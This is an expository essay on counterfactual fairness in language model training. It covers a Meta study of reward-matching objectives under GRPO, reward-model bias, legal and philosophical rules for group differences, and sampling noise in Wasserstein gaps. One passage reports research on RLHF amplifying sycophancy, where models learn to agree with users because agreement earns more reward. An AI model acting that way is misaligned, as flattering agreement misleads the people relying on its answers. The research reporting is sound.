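The objections do not rule out a narrower criterion, which would compare the substance and tone of responses instead of their wording, and require a match only where the group term is irrelevant to the request. Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed this criterion in October 2026 and trained a model to follow it. In their view, a Black user and a white user should get the same cooking instructions, but a request for notable female filmmakers should produce different names from a request for male ones.

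### The same behaviour in different words

Let x and x′ again be a prompt and its counterfactual, and let H(Y) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response Y. Where the group term is irrelevant, Demir and colleagues require, for every possible behaviour h,

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

A model that recommends a fixed-rate mortgage in 90% of its responses to women and 60% of its responses to otherwise identical men violates this condition, even if every response is friendly and well written. A test of sentiment alone could miss the problem. The condition allows names and pronouns to differ, so it is weaker than requiring every text to be equally likely for both groups, but it is stronger than matching one measure because it covers advice, assumptions and tone together.

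A developer can't train a model on this condition directly because there is no general formula for H(Y). Even with one, a training step that samples 16 responses per prompt would rarely produce the same combination of advice, assumptions and tone twice, so the developer couldn't estimate each combination's probability.

Demir and colleagues instead use the reward model's score. This is a good substitute if the score depends only on H(Y), because two prompts that lead to the same distribution of behaviour then also have the same distribution of scores.

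### Three labels for pairs of prompts

Whether the condition applies to a pair depends on its label:

| Label | When it applies | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Both versions call for the same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | The group changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
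| Agnostic | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,636 compare Black and white people and 946 compare women and men. Most of the underlying prompts come from public collections of health questions and general requests to AI assistants. Kimi K2.5, a language model from China, wrote the two versions of each prompt by replacing or adding a group term. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the pairs and assigned the labels, following a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts.

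Under the policy, a labeller can call a pair dependent for four reasons: one version is factually impossible, the answer has to list different people, the group changes a health or risk assessment, or the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The labeller must also name the content that would differ. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default.

### How ordinary training rewards tailored responses

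Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model itself learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response, y⁺, to the second, y⁻:

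P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 73%. Because only differences within one prompt matter, the scores would fit the human judgements equally well if every answer to a man's prompt got 2 more points. A score of 9 for a man's answer and 7 for a woman's therefore does not show that the man's answer is better.

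The training method in the Meta study, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), avoids this problem by never comparing scores across prompts. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation (*RM-R1*, 2025). Scores of 6 and 8 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 9 and 11. This removes any bonus that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt. But it also means a model can give one group consistently better answers without penalty.

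The reward model can also encourage different answers. Demir and colleagues tested a model from the family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. They used it to score the same responses under both versions of each invariant prompt. Responses scored higher under the white version in 69.0% of race comparisons and under the male version in 73.8% of gender comparisons, with average differences of 0.243 and 0.236 points.

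A constant preference of this kind has no effect on GRPO. However, the difference also depended on which prompt had produced the response. Responses written for white users scored 0.331 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black prompt, while responses written for Black users scored only 0.153 points higher. Half the gap, about 0.09 points, is a bonus a response gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender the bonus was about 0.15. This bonus does affect training, because it favours responses tailored to the group in the prompt.

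Other reward models favour other groups. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of identical answers. A reward model they trained on Reddit legal advice scored the woman's version higher in about 90% of comparisons. Their reward models generally favoured women over men and Black people over white people across four Reddit datasets, but tended to favour white people over Black people on a dataset of machine-written answers. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training but similar ones afterwards, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

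Even a small bonus can have a large effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model. If β is 0.1 and a tailored response scores 0.15 points more than a neutral one, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against the neutral one by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a similar mechanism behind models' growing tendency to agree with users: when agreeing responses have a higher average reward, training makes agreement more common.

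### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four changes to the training of invariant pairs.

Next-word matching (Response Matching) compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts at every position in a response, given the same text so far. It adds a penalty based on the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when no word is possible under both prompts. Even harmless differences in names and pronouns add to this penalty.

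Reward averaging (Reward Symmetrization) scores each response twice, first under its own prompt. For the second score, a program swaps the group words in the response, and the reward model scores the new version under the counterfactual prompt. The program turns "She can call her doctor" into "He can call his doctor" and leaves phrases such as "White House" alone, but does not change names. The response's reward is the average of the two scores. This discourages responses that score well for only one group but does not rule them out. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which still beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

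Mean matching (Reward Expectation Matching) uses the average reward of the responses to each prompt, μ and μ′, and minimises

½(μ − μ′)²

It ignores wording, so pronouns cost nothing. But it compares scores from different prompts, which need not be on the same scale.

Same-prompt matching (Transformed Reward Expectation Matching) corrects this. It rewrites the responses to one group's prompt for the other group, using the same word-swapping program, and compares them with the other group's own responses under that group's prompt. It then does the same in the other direction.

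### Same-prompt matching by hand

Suppose a woman and a man ask the same question about mortgages, and the model writes two responses to each. The reward model adds 2 points to everything under the man's prompt:

| Scored under | Responses written for the woman | Responses written for the man |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's prompt | 6 and 8 (average 7) | 7 and 9 (average 8) |
| The man's prompt | 8 and 10 (average 9) | 9 and 11 (average 10) |

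Mean matching would compare the woman's average score of 7 with the man's 10. Two points of that gap come from the reward model's scale and only one from the responses. If the woman's responses became as good as the man's, the averages would still be 8 and 10, and mean matching would keep pushing them together, even if that made the man's responses worse.

Same-prompt matching compares the scores within each row. Subtracting the average for the rewritten responses from the average for the group's own responses gives −1 under the woman's prompt and 1 under the man's. The penalty is

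½(−1)² + ½(1)² = 1

and it falls to zero once the two sets of responses are equally good.

Training reduces the penalty by adjusting the score of each response. The adjustment depends on the two gaps and on how far the response is from the average of its set, and a factor α, which Demir and colleagues set to 0.1, controls its size. The better response to the woman is 1 point above average under both prompts, so it gains 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. The better response to the man loses 0.2. Since GRPO would otherwise score both at 1, they end up with 1.2 and 0.8. (The actual formula leaves each response out of its own set's average to avoid a statistical bias, which makes little difference with 16 responses.)

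Training still favours the better answer for both people, but more strongly for the woman. But if both gaps were larger than 5 points, the adjustment would outweigh the ordinary score and training would favour the worse answer to the man. Doubling α to 0.2 further reduced one measured difference between groups but lowered general response quality.

### What happened in training

Demir and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that did not mention people, to minimise initial bias. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each of the four objectives and with ordinary GRPO. In each run, they trained the model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

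Three language models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek judged the responses on four questions:

- Would the core advice stay the same if the group changed?
- Does the response assume the same ability and sophistication as it would for someone whose group is unstated?
- Are its warmth, formality, directness and hedging consistent across groups?
- Does it avoid commenting on the group when the group is irrelevant?

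Each judge gave 0 to 4 points per question, and the researchers converted the median judge's average to a scale of 0 to 100.

They also used forced-choice tests. One was DiscrimEval, which consists of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers compared the logarithm of the odds of "yes" between groups, so probabilities of 60% and 50% would give a gap of 0.41. Another was a subset of Wang and colleagues' difference-awareness benchmark, including 698 questions that call for equal treatment.

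Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful according to the reward model but widened the differences between groups. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the lowest scores from the judges on all four questions. The other four objectives reached similar rewards on prompts that mention nobody, such as "What is 5G?", and same-prompt matching got the highest scores from the judges. But all four objectives only slowed the growth of bias. With mean matching, for example, the final DiscrimEval gap was far above its starting value.

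Three published examples give an idea of the differences. Each score belongs to whichever of the two responses the judges rated lower:

| Request | Ordinary GRPO | Same-prompt matching |
|---|---|---|
| Help a Black or white grandmother choose a Medicare plan | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Describe the schooling of a typical male or female chef | 60.9 | 92.2 |
| Write a data-visualisation assignment for a male or female student | 85.9 | 100.0 |

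Reward averaging reduced stereotypes but added paragraphs of commentary about the user's group. The model compared mortgage options neutrally for a man, but its answer to a woman who asked the same question included the claims that women often prefer fixed rates and that career interruptions make variable rates riskier for them. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts, so averaging does not discourage it.

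Lamparth and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from shifting the problem elsewhere, and recommend examining what the trained model writes.

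The Meta study examines the trained model's responses for bias. Its evidence that training preserved general quality is weaker, because it relies on the reward model used in training. One model trained with next-word matching recommended Test Track to both a boy and a girl visiting Disneyland in California, although the ride is in Florida.

The judges' scores are also limited because each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt. This works for visible stereotypes, but if a model gave women slightly simpler advice without mentioning gender, no single response would reveal it. The three judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Averages over many responses are more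 reliable than individual ratings.

The experiment is good evidence that training with this reward model can widen group differences in a small model. It is weaker evidence of how much they widen in commercial systems, because every training prompt in the main experiment mentioned a race or gender and the model started with very little bias.

### Why next-word matching failed in free text

Next-word matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse than same-prompt matching in open-ended responses. A forced-choice answer depends mainly on the prediction directly after the prompt, which the penalty makes similar. Small differences add up over the hundreds of predictions in an open-ended response.

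Suppose the responses to the two prompts have a 1% chance of diverging at each word. One-word answers will then differ 1% of the time, while 400-word responses will differ 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%, of the time.

After that, the similarity that the penalty enforces is less useful, because the penalty compares predictions that follow the same text and the two responses now contain different texts. If one mentions "Black-led" organisations, its next sentences are likely to stay on that subject. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes a related build-up of errors in models that learn to predict the next word of existing text and then have to continue their own.

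The penalty is also an average over the whole response, so a divergence of 0.5 at one word in 500 adds only 0.001, even if that word changes the subject of everything that follows.

In one example, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model's predictions from the same preceding text diverged by an average of only 0.005 between the two prompts, but the words of the finished responses diverged by 0.275. The model told the white user to diversify income and invest, and pointed the Black user towards community groups, churches and mentors.

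Earlier work also found that short tests of bias are a poor guide to bias in longer text. In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues, including Chirag Nagpal, who also worked on the Meta study, compared three short tests of gender bias with three writing tasks (bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners). Across seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the writing tasks. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned the popular multiple-choice test BBQ into story prompts and also got inconsistent results from the two formats. In the Meta study, ordinary GRPO reduced measured bias on BBQ, but the judges' scores for its open-ended responses fell.

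But a good result on one kind of free text does not guarantee a good result on another. Lum and colleagues found that bias was largely uncorrelated across their three writing tasks, so same-prompt matching would need further tests before anyone relied on it for, say, children's stories.

### Prompts where the group matters

In Garg and colleagues' toxicity experiments, the penalty changed a classifier's scores even for comments to which it did not apply, so matching could also affect the exempted prompts. Demir and colleagues checked for this by training on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together. They applied reward averaging or same-prompt matching only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest.

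For dependent prompts, the judges asked whether a response used the group information, used it sensibly and kept an appropriate tone. A judge could give a high score for use only after identifying the claim or recommendation that made the answer better than one that ignored the group. Repeating the group term did not count. The overall scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under both alternatives. The models used group information about as much under all three methods, so matching the invariant pairs did not stop them from using it on dependent prompts.

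The forced-choice results were less favourable. On questions that require different treatment, same-prompt matching was less accurate than both ordinary GRPO and reward averaging, so the spillover that Garg and colleagues observed may still occur in a milder form. On DiscrimEval, all three methods ended with equally large gaps, so adding the other prompts to training removed the new objectives' advantage on that test.

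### Equal average rewards can hide different advice

Same-prompt matching is weaker than the matching criterion because it compares averages instead of distributions, so it can miss a difference in spread. For example, it could be satisfied even if women got uniformly mediocre answers and men got a mixture of terrible and excellent ones.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping Meta team, suggests how a stronger objective might work. Its method trains a model to produce chosen proportions of different kinds of output, such as mathematical solutions in five languages. It sorts a group of responses into categories and, in the simplest version, rewards each response with the target share of its category minus the actual share. If 8 of 16 solutions are in English and the target is a fifth, each English solution gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

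For a counterfactual pair, a developer could group responses into categories by reward or by the advice they give, then use each category's share of responses under one prompt as the target for the other. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this, and someone would have to define the categories in advance.

Even identical reward distributions do not guarantee identical behaviour. If a model always recommends fixed-rate mortgages to women and variable-rate ones to men, and the reward model gives all of these responses 5 points, the rewards are distributed identically for both groups. The condition on H(Y) would expose the difference, but nobody can train on it.

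Another approach is to correct the reward model before using it to train the language model. Kumar and colleagues added random statements of race or gender to the answers in their training data and kept the original human preferences. This greatly reduced the effect of such statements on the reward model's accuracy and cost little accuracy on the unmodified data. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add fairness constraints to the reward model's training and prove that the resulting fairness carries over to the language model. On US employment data, their demographic parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007.

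Someone using these methods must also decide whether an attribute is relevant. Kumar and colleagues assume that stating a user's group never changes which answer is better. Choi and colleagues separate sensitive attributes from "unrestricted" ones that may affect a response, and suggest that an educational chatbot could take account of a student's age but not gender.

### The moral judgement in the labels

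In the Meta study, the label on each prompt pair, invariant or dependent, records whether the attribute is relevant. In the Medicare example, the model trained with ordinary GRPO mentioned unequal access to care for Black seniors and suggested searching for Black Medicare advisers. The judges treated this as a fault because the pair was labeled invariant. If it had been labeled dependent, they would have asked whether the information was useful. The large change in this example's score is therefore an improvement only if the invariant label is right.

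The default towards invariance could therefore have a considerable effect. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 77% of the pairs in the health collection as invariant, although race and sex are sometimes relevant to health. Many health questions have the same answer for everyone, so most of these labels may well be correct, but the study does not report how often human experts would agree with them.

The results on the agnostic pairs are somewhat reassuring. On these borderline cases, models trained with reward averaging or same-prompt matching scored higher than the model trained with ordinary GRPO, whether the judges used the questions for invariant prompts or those for dependent prompts.

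Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels express "contestable normative claims" and say that their contribution is the method, not the moral standard. They plan to publish the prompt pairs but not the judges' instructions or the way they divided the data, because they don't want to present their own judgements as the correct answers.

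## Who decides which differences are legitimate

Both sides accept that a model should sometimes take account of a person's group and sometimes ignore it, but they disagree about who should decide when, and by what rule. Two examples make the proposed rules easier to compare. In one, a user asks what could be causing a patient's sudden pain in the lower abdomen, first for a woman and then for a man. In the other, a user asks for a job reference for an accountant, first for Anna and then for Paul.

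Most people would expect the medical answers to differ, because this pain can come from a pregnancy outside the womb in a woman or a twisted testicle in a man. They would expect the references to differ only in names and pronouns. A good rule should explain both expectations and help with cases where intuitions conflict.

### Law and regulators

Huang and colleagues suggested that law or regulators might define fair behaviour, and built their method to enforce whatever definition it is given. The law has the advantage of being public, and courts can settle disputes about it. US federal law generally prohibits discrimination by race, sex and other protected attributes, which suggests that Anna and Paul should get equal references.

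But the general principle has many exceptions. Wang and colleagues explain that US employers may discriminate on the basis of qualifications necessary to their business, and that the government may sometimes discriminate for national security or to remedy past discrimination. The military draft applies to men but not women. Wang and colleagues' legal benchmark deliberately includes rules that readers may consider bad as well as good, so a model's correct description of the law doesn't show that a difference is fair.

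The law also changes, and it does not cover everything. The benchmark reflects US law at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues see a recent trend towards ignoring group differences and cite the Supreme Court's decision against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. They add that this does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that consider groups, and that such policies generally do not apply to models that generate text. For the medical prompt, a ban on sex discrimination is little help in choosing which diagnoses to mention, because that choice depends on medical evidence.

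### Approved causal paths

Causal rules approve or forbid particular routes by which a person's group can influence a decision. In the medical prompt, one route runs from the patient's sex through the possibility of pregnancy to the advice. *SPARC* (2024) argues that banning every effect of sex would be too strict, because some diseases occur mainly in one sex. In the reference prompt, Anna's sex might lead to an assumption that she is warm, and then to a letter that praises her kindness instead of her accounting. A tester could approve the route through pregnancy and forbid the one through assumed warmth.

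Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two possible defaults. A sceptic objects to every route from the group to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable", such as the department to which a student applies. Someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy for the group, such as a name. For a proxy N and a prediction R, the benevolent rule requires

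Pr(R | do(N = n)) = Pr(R | do(N = n′))

where "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value. If N is the group term in a prompt and R is the score of the response, this is the matching criterion with a tolerance of zero.

The rule forbids different medical advice if the tester labels "woman" a proxy, and it allows a worse reference if the tester does not label "Anna" one. The tester has to know already that sex is relevant to the medical request and irrelevant to the reference to get the expected answers. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on human judgment. They define a resolving variable as one that the group influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory", and a proxy as a variable that people choose to label as one.

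Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a way to remove only the unfair influence. Under their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair routes alone. Suppose the strength of a reference, R, depends on the candidate's sex, A (1 for a woman and 0 for a man), and on the length of any career break in months, B. Women's breaks are 10 months longer on average:

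B = 2 + 10A + individual variation

R = 70 − 3A − 0.5B

A woman with a 12-month break gets 70 − 3 − 6 = 61. If only the direct effect of sex is unfair, the correction restores 3 points and she gets 64. If the effect of sex through career breaks is also unfair, the correction also takes 10 months off her break and she gets 69. This second correction would raise a woman with a 20-month break from 57 to 65, because it still deducts points for the 10 months of her break that are not due to her sex.

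The equations give no reason to prefer 64 over 69. Chiappa and Gillam take the list of unfair routes as given. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that if the list includes every route, the rule becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness. Swapping Anna for Paul leaves the 12-month career break in the prompt, so the swap detects only the direct effect of 3 points. A tester who relies on it has accepted the route through career breaks as legitimate, perhaps without noticing.

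People can also disagree about a causal path that seems easy to approve. Chiappa and Gillam write that the effect of sex on admission to Berkeley through choice of department "is not unfair". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the separation of sex from choice of department that this judgment requires, because they consider the pattern of applications part of what sex is as a social status.

Even an agreed list of approved variables may not settle which differences are legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues constructed two causal models that produce exactly the same statistics, so no analysis of the records alone could tell them apart. In one, all of the group's influence on the best prediction passes through an approved variable; in the other, some of it does not. Someone testing a language model is in a better position because they can change the prompt. For example, if the possibility of pregnancy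 explains part of the difference in medical advice, stating that the woman has had a negative pregnancy test should reduce that difference.

### Two readings of discrimination law

American legal scholars have long disagreed about what makes discrimination wrong. *The American Civil Rights Tradition: Anticlassification or Antisubordination?* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) names two views in its title. On the anticlassification view, discrimination is wrong because it sorts individuals by an irrelevant or arbitrary characteristic and so denies them opportunities for which they are qualified. On the antisubordination view, it is wrong because it helps keep a group in a lower social position. Racial school segregation was wrong on both views because it classified children by race and implied that Black people were inferior.

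The matching criterion is close to anticlassification because it compares individual prompts and counts a difference the same whichever group it favors. A supporter of antisubordination would want to know which group does worse and whether the difference adds to an existing disadvantage. The Wasserstein-1 distance shows neither, although a tester could report the difference in average scores alongside it.

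Both views lead to the expected verdicts on the two prompts, but for different reasons. Anticlassification allows the medical answers to differ because sex is relevant to the diagnosis, and forbids a colder reference for Anna because sex is irrelevant to her accounting. Antisubordination allows different medical answers because they serve both patients, and would forbid identical advice based only on men's symptoms. It also forbids the colder reference, but it might permit a warmer one for a woman in a field that has long excluded women, which anticlassification would not.

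Antisubordination requires a list of disadvantaged groups. According to an essay in Boston Review, critics of the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who defends a similar principle, often ask whether it protects elderly people, disabled people, gay people or the poor. The same problem arises if Paul applies to teach in a nursery, where men are rare. He belongs to a minority in that job but not to a group that has generally had low social status.

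Judges sometimes adopt neither view. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found that swing justices on the Supreme Court had voted both for and against race-conscious remedies out of concern about social divisiveness. Applying this concern to a language model would mean considering how people react to a difference as well as whom it helps. A reference that openly commented on Anna's sex might cause resentment even if the comment was meant to help her.

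### Rawls's difference principle

Wang and colleagues offer John Rawls's difference principle as "a point of guidance" on when to treat groups differently. It allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The principle gives a reason to support affirmative action, which their benchmark covers, and to oppose differences that favour people who are already better off.

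The difference principle barely applies to the medical prompt. A woman and a man who hear about different conditions both get the advice they need, so there is no inequality to justify. The principle is also hard to apply to the reference letter. A stronger letter for Anna would help her, but the least advantaged applicant might be a man from a poor family. Rawls also wrote the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for single letters. Competition for jobs falls mainly under fair equality of opportunity, which he gave priority over the difference principle.

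The principle also seems to give language models too little guidance, since most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested applied it to nearly every question about affirmative action. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could give more specific instructions, such as limiting affirmative action to occupations where marginalised groups are underrepresented. Such an instruction is easier to follow because someone has already made the difficult judgement.

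### What users expect

A developer could instead ask users what they want. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues did this in *One-Size-Fits-All* (2023) for the short replies that email and messaging programs suggest. They contrasted invariance, where a system behaves the same whatever group a message signals, with adaptation, where its behaviour varies with the group.

The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, ran five case studies with 491 people in the United States, whom they recruited through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker. They varied one feature of a message at a time:

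- a name, such as Annie or Salim
- a parental role, such as "Mom" in place of "Jennifer"
- a country, such as Italy or Serbia
- dialect, with or without features of African American English such as "we be having so much fun"
- style, such as "reallly" for "really"

Each participant saw a message with two possible replies and chose the first, the second, both or neither. One reply was a common suggestion, and the other differed from it in one respect, such as formality or an assumption about gender. Participants also said whether replies should never, sometimes or always adapt to the feature, and most explained why.

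Those who favoured adaptation wanted replies to follow social norms, respect cultural differences, use relevant information and match the sender's way of writing. One objected to calling a father "man", and another thought "a safe trip" suited a country at war better than "a fun trip". Those who favoured invariance wanted standard English, thought adaptation unnecessary or too hard for a computer, or worried about false assumptions. For example, "Daddy" might mean a romantic partner, and a person's country does not show what they like to do. Some found even correct guesses "creepy".

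People were more willing to accept adaptation to style than to names. On dialect, similar shares answered "never" and "always". The 14 participants who said they spoke African American English were 21.6% more likely to choose "sometimes" or "always". Lucy and colleagues suggest that people who don't need adaptation may see no problem with invariance. This is plausible, but in a group of 14, one person's answer would change the result by about 7 percentage points. In the study of style, people who used the informal features were less likely to want replies to always adapt.

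Participants' stated views did not always match their choices. In the study of names, 39.3% said that a system should never infer gender from a name, but others chose or wrote replies that did so, such as "he" for Tony. Some said that names reveal gender less clearly than parental roles do, yet participants preferred the stereotypical pronouns about as often for Michael and Jennifer (41.1%) as for parents (43.9%). These figures compare groups of answers, so they don't show how many individuals contradicted themselves, but they suggest that a developer would get different rules by asking people for principles than by observing which replies they choose.

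A more serious problem is that the people whose judgments are used can be prejudiced. In a pilot version of the study, Lucy and colleagues asked people to compare how usable one reply was for two different messages. Some rated the reply lower because they considered the name in one message "bad" or unusual, or because they thought the message in African American English was ungrammatical. A developer who simply followed such ratings would build in the prejudice that a fairness test is supposed to detect. Lucy and colleagues redesigned the task to avoid this.

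The study is good evidence of the reasons people give and how much they disagree. Its percentages are weak evidence about users in general, because the participants were English-speaking American crowdworkers whose demographic details the researchers mostly did not collect. The study is an even weaker guide to medical advice or job references, where a mistake does more harm than an awkward email. The participants' reasons still apply there to some extent. They would support using a patient's sex where it provides medical information, without assuming that every woman can become pregnant. For the reference, they would support using the pronouns in the request and assuming nothing else about Anna.

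### Choices built into products

Developers have to make these decisions even when nobody has agreed on a rule. Lucy and colleagues also tested three reply systems, two of which were then in use in messaging applications. For the vast majority of country names, they found cases where a system suggested no reply, as happened with the name "Adolph". Programs often use lists of blocked words to avoid offensive output. A system that never suggested a reply to a message naming a country would satisfy the matching criterion, but it would deny the service to everyone who mentioned one.

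Another option is to leave the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's gender, and Wang and colleagues describe how a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works when the answers are short and the user knows which one is right, but less well for the question about abdominal pain, which patients ask because they do not know which conditions apply to them.

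Demir and colleagues provide a more detailed policy. Under it, the medical prompts would be labeled dependent, since sex changes the health assessment, and the references would be labeled invariant by default. They state that the views in the paper are their own, so the policy does not represent how Meta wants its products to behave.

### A case that divides the rules

The two prompts are easy because nearly every rule gives the same answers. Suppose instead that Anna and Paul have each just returned from ten months of parental leave, and that employers are more likely to hold the leave against a woman than against a man. The model could add a sentence to Anna's reference saying the leave has not affected her work, and omit it from Paul's.

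| Rule | Is the extra sentence acceptable? | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It depends on the country and its exceptions | Whether a lawful difference is also a fair one |
| Approved paths | Yes, if employers' likely reaction is an approved route | Which routes to approve |
| Anticlassification | No, because the letter should not depend on Anna's sex | Whether employers' prejudice makes her sex relevant |
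| Antisubordination | Yes, if it reduces a disadvantage that women face | Whether the sentence helps women or draws attention to the leave |
| Difference principle | Perhaps, if it is compatible with equal opportunity | Who is least advantaged |
| Users' expectations | Users would probably disagree | Whose expectations count |

None of these rules settles the case without a prior view of what fairness is for. Someone who thinks its purpose is to keep sex from influencing each decision will reject the sentence, while someone who wants women and men to have equal chances of getting the job may accept it. More data could show whether the sentence improves Anna's chances, but not which aim should have priority.

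The rules still help locate a disagreement. Two people who both accept antisubordination can test whether the sentence helps, but a dispute between antisubordination and anticlassification is about values. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging scores across their benchmarks because the benchmarks reflect different commitments. A tester using the matching criterion could likewise label the prompts under two rules and report both results. If a model passes under both, the verdict doesn't depend on which rule is chosen.

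This requires the tester to publish the labels. Because Demir and colleagues withheld their judges' instructions, their moral judgements are harder for others to challenge. Dwork and colleagues propose a public standard that is open to revision, which seems better suited to a question on which reasonable people disagree.

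## Does a measured gap show sensitivity to the group?

If scores differ when a tester changes a group term that everyone agrees is irrelevant to the prompt, the group may not be the reason. Two sets of responses to the same prompt also differ by chance, and many models change their answers after any rewording, even one that keeps the meaning. A tester has to rule out both explanations before concluding that a model responds to the group.

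### How far apart chance puts two samples

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between two cumulative curves, so its expected value is the average gap between them at each cut-off, added up over all cut-offs. Suppose both samples contain n scores from the same prompt, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

1. At a cut-off t, the true share of scores at or below t is t. A sample's share varies around this value with a variance of t(1 − t)/n. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses the general form of this variance to show how quickly the distance shrinks as samples grow.
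2. The gap between two independent samples has twice that variance. It roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the average size of such a gap, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. This makes the average gap at t equal to (2/√π) · √(t(1 − t)/n).
3. The curve √(t(1 − t)) is a semicircle with a diameter of 1, so the area under it is π/8.

Multiplying these together gives

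E[W₁] ≈ (2/√π) · (π/8) · (1/√n) = √π/(4√n) ≈ 0.443/√n

The result is 0.014 with 1,000 responses per prompt and 0.063 with 50. Jang, Won and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, write the same expectation more intuitively, as the average gap between scores of the same rank in the two samples, from lowest to highest.

Halving the chance distance takes four times as many responses. If the tolerance is 0.01, a tester needs about 2,000 responses per prompt to bring the average chance distance down to the tolerance, and nearly 8,000 to bring it down to 0.005.

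Scores that are not evenly spread can produce more or less noise, up to a limit. Replacing t with the true cumulative share F(t) turns the semicircle into √(F(t)(1 − F(t))), which never exceeds 1/2. The average chance distance is therefore at most about 0.018 with 1,000 responses and 0.080 with 50. The distance between the baker and the accountant, from 1,000 continuations each, is 0.13, about seven times the 0.018 limit, so chance cannot explain it.

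### Fifty human ratings

The human ratings need more care. Huang and colleagues had raters label each sentence negative, neutral or positive, scored these labels 0, 0.5 and 1, and used two raters per sentence. Ignoring the averaging between raters, the expected chance distance between two sets of 50 sentences depends on how common each label is:

| Labels for both sets | Expected distance |
|---|---|
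| All neutral | 0 |
| 10% negative, 80% neutral, 10% positive | 0.048 |
| One third each | 0.075 |
| Half negative, half positive | 0.080 |

The gaps of 0.333 and 0.291 before training are far above all of these values, but the gap of 0.056 between designers and accountants after training is not. The trained model may treat designers and accountants identically, or there may still be a difference too small to detect with 50 sentences. The remaining gap of 0.155 for Libya and Iceland is probably real, but if half the labels were negative and half positive, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

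The raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 after correction for chance, which adds to the uncertainty. Each set may also have contained fewer than 50 sentences. In a related test, Huang and colleagues dropped sentences that either rater considered partly positive and partly negative, and they may have done the same here.

Averaging over many prompts does not remove the noise, because a distance is never negative. If a model treats two groups alike, the measured difference between their average scores might be +0.02 on one prompt and −0.02 on another. These differences average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.02. Even if it treated all 29 occupations identically, a model with evenly spread scores would get an individual score of about 0.014, however many pairs the tester averaged.

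*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves that several common measures of differences between groups have this upward bias. For one measure, the variance between groups, the excess equals the average sampling variance, so a tester can estimate and subtract it. On a real income dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences, while the corrected one did not. The bias matters most when the true difference is small. When it is large, errors in either direction mostly cancel, so subtracting 0.063 from 0.333 would be a mistake.

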